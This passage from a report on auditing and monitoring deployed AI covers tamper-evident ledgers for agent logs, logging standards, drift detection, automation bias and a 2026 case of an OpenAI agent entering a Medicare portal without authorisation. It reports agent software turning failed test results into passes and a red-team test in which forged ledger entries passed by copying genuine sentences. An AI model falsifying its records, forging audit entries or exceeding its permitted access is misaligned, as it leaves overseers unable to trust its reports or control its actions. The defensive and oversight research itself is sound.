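Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it tended to flag everything. The models also overstated their evidence: they labeled the passages they quoted as supported by something other than the agent's own words 18 to 55 percentage points more often than was true. An agency that uses a language model to review its agents' logs should therefore be cautious when the model reports that the evidence is solid.

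The researchers instead had separate software keep a ledger at two points that an agent can't avoid. The ledger recorded messages between the agent and the model, as well as the programs the agent started and the files it changed. A simple program then compared the ledger with the agent's own record. It counted events missing from the agent's record as omissions and treated events missing from the ledger as suspect. The comparison found 109 alterations in a test on 115 altered records from new runs, which the researchers had not used to write the rules for reading each format.

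False alarms were harder to measure in that test. Agents' software legitimately adds some text, so the comparison needs a list of exceptions. The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only exceptions chosen beforehand, and one after the researchers had read the records and added more exceptions. The later test described above, which produced no false alarms on 84 clean records, is more convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before it began. An inspector who uses the method should expect to adapt it to each new log format.

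Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by giving a model the comparison rules and the ledger and asking it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record passed. A one-line fix stopped 50 further attempts, though the stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one agent.

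In another test, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the message log, so comparing messages did not reveal the change. But the ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs in which the test had failed. The same applies to the perimeter tool. If faulty software shows the analyst yesterday's image and logs it as today's, the tool's log will match the analyst's console, but the camera's own storage would reveal the error.

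The ledger can miss a change to the last result a tool returns, because the agent never sends that result back to the model. It also took up between 1.08 and 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, depending on how the researchers stored it. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. To check themselves, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched exactly. If a base runs a model on its own isolated machines, no provider has a copy, so a different section or an outside body would have to keep the ledger.

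### Three unfinished standards

An agency could require all of this in its contracts, but citing a common standard would be easier. Three such standards are in preparation.

| Draft | Stage in September 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Which events trigger an entry, what it contains, storage and access | Which records would settle a particular claim |
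| prEN 18229-1 | Awaiting approval | Logging for the EU AI Act, including face and other biometric searches | Much of the choice of events, which depends on the system's risks |
| IETF draft on agent identity | First working-group draft | Agents' permissions and minimum audit fields | The policy itself, the compliance criteria and the details of each action |

The 2025 version of ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts the events that trigger logging into three groups: ordinary operation (such as a user's request), automated monitoring (such as a sign of model drift) and human oversight (such as a manual intervention). It separates required from recommended information and includes rules on third-party access. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is realistic,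 but it means that the first serious incident may reveal that necessary information was never logged and can't be recovered.

The ISO/IEC draft defines auditability as the ability to collect and provide the evidence needed for an audit. The draft counts internal audits as audits, so it doesn't require an outside examiner. None of its clause headings mentions a record kept by a second writer.

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. It has a separate clause on each of the four items that the AI Act requires in logs for remote biometric identification. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal,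 a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Act excludes army bases, but a defence ministry could still write the standard into a contract.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on the draft about agents. According to Zhao, the draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but only from software that claims to follow it. It also states that the way people approve actions while an agent is running may need more design work. The draft's minimum audit fields leave out details such as an email's recipient. Separate guidance from the security organisation OWASP recommends recording these details, and an agency should add them to its own requirements.

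### Logs that contain secrets

The people who run these systems also have good reasons to record less, since a log can expose informants or weak points. A complete log can be more sensitive than any single entry because the entries together reveal what the agency is interested in. If the whole log is classified at the level of its most secret entry, few inspectors will be able to read any of it.

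Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and short redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter control. Checking the order of events would then require a lower clearance, and an inspector could request a particular image only when it mattered. Anyone with the image could confirm that its hash matched the one in the log.

Beshane warns that hashing doesn't make short or predictable data confidential. An eight-digit phone number has only 100 million possible values, so someone with the hash could try them all within minutes. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing prevents this, if the agency stores that number separately and keeps it secret.

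Logs can also expose the people who work with them. The perimeter log contains every decision analyst 118 made at four in the morning and how long each took. A supervisor could use it to give a tired analyst a break or to punish slow work, and analysts who fear punishment have a reason to click faster. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers. They also want a record kept of who accesses the trail.

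### Keeping evidence and deleting data

The cost of storage depends mostly on the images. If the base logs 10,000 records a day, each with one kilobyte of text and a two-megabyte image, a year of text takes up less than 4 gigabytes and a year of images about 7 terabytes. The base could keep text records for years and most images for a few months. It could keep images longer if they relate to alerts or complaints, along with a random sample of those that scored below the threshold.

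Removing an old record from a hash chain breaks every check that passes through it. Yet an agency may have a legal duty to delete a record, for example when a judge refuses to authorise a police search. Designers can avoid this conflict by storing the personal data outside the chain and keeping only a protected hash inside. They can also encrypt each record with its own key, chain the encrypted version, and destroy the key when the record must be deleted. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can read the record unless a copy of the key survives in a backup.

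Either method could also help an agency destroy evidence. The log should therefore record who ordered each deletion, under what authority, and which records it covered. An inspector could then tell a deletion ordered by a judge from an unexplained loss, but couldn't recover the contents. For routine deletion, it is simpler to start a new chain each month and delete each chain when its records expire, keeping its signed checkpoints.

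### Who holds the keys

A signature does little to make a log trustworthy if one person controls the whole system that produces and checks it. Beshane's guarantees do not cover an administrator who can replace the program, the keys, the logs and the verifier's settings together. On a small base, one IT sergeant might have all of that access.

Organisations often require one person to approve a payment and another to make it. The base could similarly have the security unit run the imagery tool, the communications section run the dispatch log, and a third office hold the key that signs checkpoints. The inspector would bring a separate copy of the verifying software and the public key. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues gave the two programs that wrote the ledger separate database accounts and confined each run to a network that traffic could leave only through the logging software.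 No outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs. This is good evidence that technical separation can withstand an agent, but separation wouldn't stop two officers from agreeing to alter both logs. It also needs more staff, which a small unit may not have.

### Getting evidence off an isolated network

Sending whole logs off a classified network is slow, because somebody has to review them before release and the recipient needs secure storage. A checkpoint is much easier to move. It consists of a hash, a record count, a date and a signature, which together take up little more than 100 bytes, so the base could print it on a sheet of paper and give it to a courier. The person who holds it outside the base couldn't reconstruct any records from it, and so may not need access to the secrets in the log. The inspector could later visit the base, read the full log there and compare it with the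 paper.

A security officer might still object to daily checkpoints because the number of records could reveal that the base had an unusually busy night. The base could prevent this by padding the log to a fixed size. Malicious software could also hide stolen data in a value that looks like a hash, but it could leak only 32 bytes a day this way, and software run by another section could detect the substitution by recomputing each hash before release.

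If the courier comes once a week, the base has up to a week to rewrite records before an outsider holds the checkpoint. It can reduce this risk by giving an hourly checkpoint to another section on the same network, but that section answers to the same commander. The isolated network also can't use the public time-stamping service that Dai and colleagues used for their ledger, so the base needs its own reliable clock, shared by the imagery tool, the console and the dispatch system. It also needs a record of every correction to that clock, so that an inspector can tell whether a patrol left early or the clock was wrong.

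## Whether monitoring catches failures in use

A tool could keep failing for months before anyone noticed, even if a complete log with accurate clocks recorded it every night. The most serious failure for the base, a tool that starts missing intruders, is also one of the hardest to see in the tool's own output.

### The monitoring cycle

The security unit first chooses a measure, such as the share of people at the fence whom the tool detects. It then needs a baseline, the measure's value when the tool is working properly. If the tool detected 95% of people in its acceptance trials, 95% is a natural baseline, but only for the conditions in those trials.

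The unit also sets a limit, the value at which somebody must respond. A tight limit causes false alarms, which engineers learn to ignore, while a loose one lets a real fault continue for longer. When the measure passes the limit, an alert should go to a named engineer, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Collecting the data may take extra work, because the tool can't log an intruder it didn't detect.

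The engineer might repair the fault, restrict the tool to clear weather, go back to an earlier version or switch the tool off. The engineer can go back only if the base kept the earlier version and the software it ran with. If the tool is switched off, people have to watch the cameras instead. If the base cut those jobs when it bought the tool, the commander may be unable to pause it despite having the authority to do so.

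An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief about AI in national security work recommends clear thresholds for when an agency should pause, update, restrict or remove a tool. It helps to agree on these in advance, because once a problem appears, the people who approved the tool will usually find a reason to wait for more data.

### Six kinds of monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a survey by Rao, Keller and colleagues. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The perimeter examples below are not from the survey.

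| Category | Question | What the base could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of known test images that the tool detects |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Cameras offline, and the delay between an image and its alert |
| Human factors | Do people get good, clear output and use it well? | How long analysts take, and how many test alerts they get wrong |
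| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Sudden bursts of similar images from one camera |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the rules? | The share of patrols that left after a confirmation |
| Large-scale impacts | What are the wider effects on people? | How often patrols stop farm workers, across every base with the same tool |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A camera could go dark because of a power cut (operational) or because someone cut its cable (security). But the list works well as a check on a unit's monitoring habits. A unit that charts only rejected alerts is measuring a small part of one or two rows.

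An average can also hide a problem that affects one group. Suppose the tool raises false alarms on 1% of images overall, but on 20 of the 100 images a day that show farm workers. The overall rate would look fine. Foalem and colleagues recommend tracking fairness between groups continuously for this reason. Practitioners who answered their survey supported the proposal, but only 22 people responded, a response rate of 0.8%.

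NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 federal staff, including some from the defence and homeland security departments, another was for 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme.

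This method is good for finding out what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes. The study focuses on generative AI, which produces text or images, although Rao and colleagues think its ideas are relevant to other kinds of AI.

### What practitioners found missing

The most basic complaint was the lack of trusted standards. One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others said it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond when a measurement looked wrong. A base could therefore report that it continuously monitors its AI tool even if it only checks that the server is running.

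Some parts of monitoring are hard to standardise, because the right measure depends on the use. A missed intruder matters more at an ammunition store than at a sports field. A standard could still require each operator to choose and record a measure, a baseline, a limit and a responsible person.

A second gap arises when several companies supply one system. The company that sold the imagery tool may have built it on another company's model and may run it on a third company's servers. The model's developer doesn't know how the base uses it unless the base tells the tool's seller and the seller passes that on. Workshop participants asked what information should pass up and down this chain, and Rao and colleagues found no settled answer. They also report that companies have little incentive to share information about incidents, and that contracts or privacy law may stop them from sharing logs.

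One participant asked, "How to conduct monitoring in an air-gapped, secure environment?" Rao and colleagues record this question about isolated networks without answering it.

Much of the monitoring cycle could run locally if the base had the test images, the monitoring software and an engineer with a clearance on site. But the supplier couldn't compare results from ten bases and see that the tool fails in fog at all of them. An adversary who read even a short weekly summary sent by courier, such as "41 of 50 detected in fog", would learn when to approach, so the summary may itself be classified.

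Cost and staffing affect whether monitoring catches failures. An organisation without enough AI experts may measure whatever is easy to collect and then become overconfident. Participants also asked whether internal monitoring can be trusted, given how many compliance failures there are.

### Why the alert count hides missed intruders

Suppose the fence is quiet and 10 of the day's 10,000 images show an intruder. The tool detects 95% of intruders and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alerts and 99.9 false ones a day. Only about 9% of its alerts are correct, even though the tool sounds very accurate, because images without an intruder outnumber those with one by 999 to 1. Suppliers' classifiers that look for rare forbidden requests have the same problem.

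Suppose the detection rate falls to 70% while the false-alarm rate stays the same. The tool finds 7 intruders a day instead of 9.5, and the total falls from about 109 alerts to about 107. The number of false alarms typically varies by about ten from day to day, so nobody would notice the drop.

The other figures the unit already has are little better. The share of alerts that careful analysts reject would rise from 91% to 93%. Confirmed alerts would fall proportionally more, from 9.5 a day to 7, but a week with fewer intruders would look the same. To tell the two apart, the unit would have to know the actual number of intruders.

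It could look for missed intruders directly by checking a random sample of the images the tool didn't flag. With detection at 70%, about 3 of the roughly 9,900 unflagged images each day show an intruder. An analyst who checks 300 of them a day, which would take fifty minutes at ten seconds an image, has about a 9% chance each day of finding one. It takes 33 days for the chance of finding none to fall to 5%, and by then the tool has missed about 100 intruders.

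Even then, one miss wouldn't prove that the tool had got worse. A tool that is working normally misses an intruder every two days on average, so the same 33 days of checking would find at least one miss about 40% of the time. The unit could improve its chances of finding misses by checking the images that scored just below the threshold, which probably include many of the missed intruders. But it would then overlook any intruder the tool scored near zero, and a miss like that may be a sign of a more serious fault.

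### Inserting images with known answers

The difficulty arises because the base doesn't know which images show intruders. It can address this by adding images whose contents it knows. Each day, software could mix 50 stored images of people at the fence into the camera stream and count how many the tool flags.

A healthy tool should detect 47 or 48 of them. At 70% detection it would find about 35, which would happen by chance with a healthy tool less than once in ten million days. The unit could set its limit at 42. A healthy tool would find 42 or fewer on about one day in 300, while the degraded tool would do so on more than 99 days in 100. A smaller decline takes longer to show. At 90% detection, the tool would reach the limit on about one day in eight, so the unit should also watch the average over several weeks.

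Airports use a similar technique, called threat image projection, to test the people who screen luggage. Software inserts a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener marks the bag as suspicious, a message explains that the item was a test. If the screener passes it, the software records a miss and notifies them. Supervisors can then measure each screener's detection rate without waiting for real weapons to appear.

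The airport system mainly tests the person, but the base can choose what to test. The count measures the tool alone if software removes the test images after the tool has scored them, or the tool and the analyst together if the resulting alerts go on to the analyst. Sending those alerts to the analyst would add about 47 to the usual 109 and raise the share of alerts showing a person from 9% to 36%, which could change how analysts behave.

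*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Test images may therefore make analysts more alert as well as measure how often they miss targets. The measured rate would then apply only while the tests continue, and a unit that ran them one week a year would underestimate how often its analysts miss targets the rest of the time.

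The method also depends on the choice of images. Fifty photographs from June can't reveal a weakness in fog. A figure pasted into a foggy picture may be easier to detect than a real person because its edges are sharp. The unit should keep replacing its test images with new ones from its own cameras, and it shouldn't give them to a supplier who might train on them. An inspector could also test the system on a set of images the unit has never seen and compare the results with the unit's own.

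The dispatch software also has to stop patrols from responding to test images. The tests create a small danger, because an analyst who is used to them may hesitate over a real intruder. Airports face the same problem and deal with it by telling screeners that an image was a test only after they have made their decision.

### Measuring drift

The unit may get an earlier warning by comparing the images the tool receives now with those it received during the trials. One common measure is the population stability index. An engineer sorts the images into groups, such as high, medium and low contrast, and calculates:

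PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the share of images in group i at the baseline, aᵢ is the share now, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Fog lowers contrast, so a foggy November might look like this:

| Contrast | Baseline share | November share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 40% | 0.08 |
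| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Low | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |

The index is 0.30. Banks use this index to check credit-scoring models and often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. The 0.25 threshold is only a convention, and the index's value depends partly on how the engineer divides the images into groups.

A high index also doesn't mean the tool has become less accurate. If the supplier trained it on plenty of foggy images, it may detect people in November as well as it did in June. The index can also stay low when the tool does become less accurate. If intruders start crawling under camouflage nets, the tool could miss nearly all of them. But intruders appear in only 10 of the 10,000 images, so even if all ten moved from the high-contrast group to the low-contrast one, the index would be about 0.00001.

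Engineers can apply the same formula to the tool's scores, with similar limits. Rao and colleagues list drift detection as an unsolved difficulty. According to research they cite, the correct answers needed to measure accuracy after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable. A drift index needs no correct answers, so engineers can easily calculate it every hour. It is probably most useful for deciding when the unit should run a more demanding test, such as one on 50 new images of people in fog.

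### Monitoring the reviewer

Analysts' performance can also change, and the unit can't measure it until someone defines the job. That means specifying what a human reviewer is "expected to verify", a question raised in the Cipher Brief piece. An instruction to "look at the alert" isn't enough. The standing order might require the analyst to decide whether the image shows a person, which side of the fence the person is on, and whether an authorised work party is in the area.

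The console log then provides two simple measures, the override rate (the share of alerts an analyst rejects) and the time per decision. Neither means much by itself. With the numbers above, a perfect analyst would reject 91% of alerts, while one who rejected every alert without looking would be right 91% of the time but let every intruder through. At a police face-matching desk, a low override rate could mean that the software is good or that staff accept whatever it suggests. An analyst's usual decision time could fall from 20 seconds to 4 because of experience or boredom.

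Test images make these figures easier to interpret. If the fast analyst still confirms nearly all the test intruders and rejects nearly all the pictures of an empty fence, the unit has little reason to worry about speed. If not, it has a reason to change the shift pattern or reduce the number of alerts.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it, or to stop looking for problems when the aid reports none. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using students in a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

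Daily experience doesn't guarantee that a trained analyst will do better than those students. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software listed similar faces, and the user decided whether any was the same person. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system in their work did no better. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. An agency that reports "a trained officer reviews every match" should therefore also report how accurate its officers are.

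Knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated task, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the size of the effect could differ among soldiers. Still, a short introductory course might make analysts trust AI more, and the base could check by comparing their errors on test images before and after the course.

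A reviewer's bias can also distort measurements of the tool's accuracy. If the unit counts every confirmed alert as correct, and tired analysts start confirming everything, the tool's recorded false alarms fall to zero and it appears more accurate, even though the analysts are reviewing alerts less carefully. The unit can avoid this by having a second person review a sample of alerts without seeing the first decision or the tool's score.

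Research on these questions seems to lag behind practitioners' needs. Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks at NIST's workshops than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest the subject is relatively underexplored. One participant asked how to document the way users change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Asking users directly is also difficult, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

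### Attacks on the system and its monitoring

Fog doesn't react to being measured, but an adversary can. The US Department of Defense covers this in the second version of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, from July 2025. According to DoD (2025), monitoring should detect three things:

- behaviour that departs from what the developers trained the model to do
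- "chaff", meaning junk data that someone sends to influence the output
- queries or inputs that make the monitoring itself more expensive

If someone drove a herd of goats along the fence every night and caused 400 extra alerts a day, the average time available for each alert would fall from 13 minutes to less than 3. If a second analyst also reviewed every alert, the extra alerts would use up that person's time too, and a real intruder would have a better chance of getting past both. Although the alert count is a poor way to detect missed intruders, it would reveal this attack, because 509 alerts in a day is far outside the normal range. An adversary who added ten alerts a day would be much harder to notice.

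The department's general cybersecurity rules already require monitoring, and the guide applies that requirement to AI. Cybersecurity teams must review each system's security controls at least once a year. They should also scan for vulnerabilities whenever they add a model. An official who authorises a system may accept the risk of leaving it unmonitored, but must document and justify the decision. An auditor can therefore ask for either a monitoring plan or the signed exception, and treat the absence of both as a finding.

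The guide is less definite about performance. It says monitoring both performance and security is of the "utmost importance" but sets no limit on how much a model's performance may decline. It says the CDAO and system owners will probably need to set those limits and decide how often to measure performance. Before a model enters use, owners should also define the conditions for retraining it. The officials who authorise systems are not responsible for how well the models perform, but performance figures should inform their decisions.

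The imagery tool could therefore pass its annual security review while missing 30% of intruders, unless its owner had separately set a minimum detection rate. The guide also gives components considerable freedom in how they meet its requirements, and it does not apply to systems already in operation. GAO's survey that summer found that some project teams were unsure whether anyone would monitor their systems.

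### How long it takes to find out

Monitoring should also measure how long a failure lasts before someone detects it, and how long word of it then takes to reach someone who can act. A 2026 case shows how long these intervals can be. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was already early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia.

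Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table uses Australian dates.

| Event | Date | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
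| The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident by reviewing past runs of its agents, so its monitoring at the time had not led anyone to stop or report it. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and accepted that it should have responded better.

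The Australian government had no detection time to report because it learned of the access from OpenAI's email. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. The email waited almost 36 hours in a public tips inbox that staff checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the access nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

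Each of these delays needs a different remedy. Better detection at OpenAI or at the agency could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. A contract or law could set a deadline for that step, and the agency could give suppliers an address that someone monitors at night.
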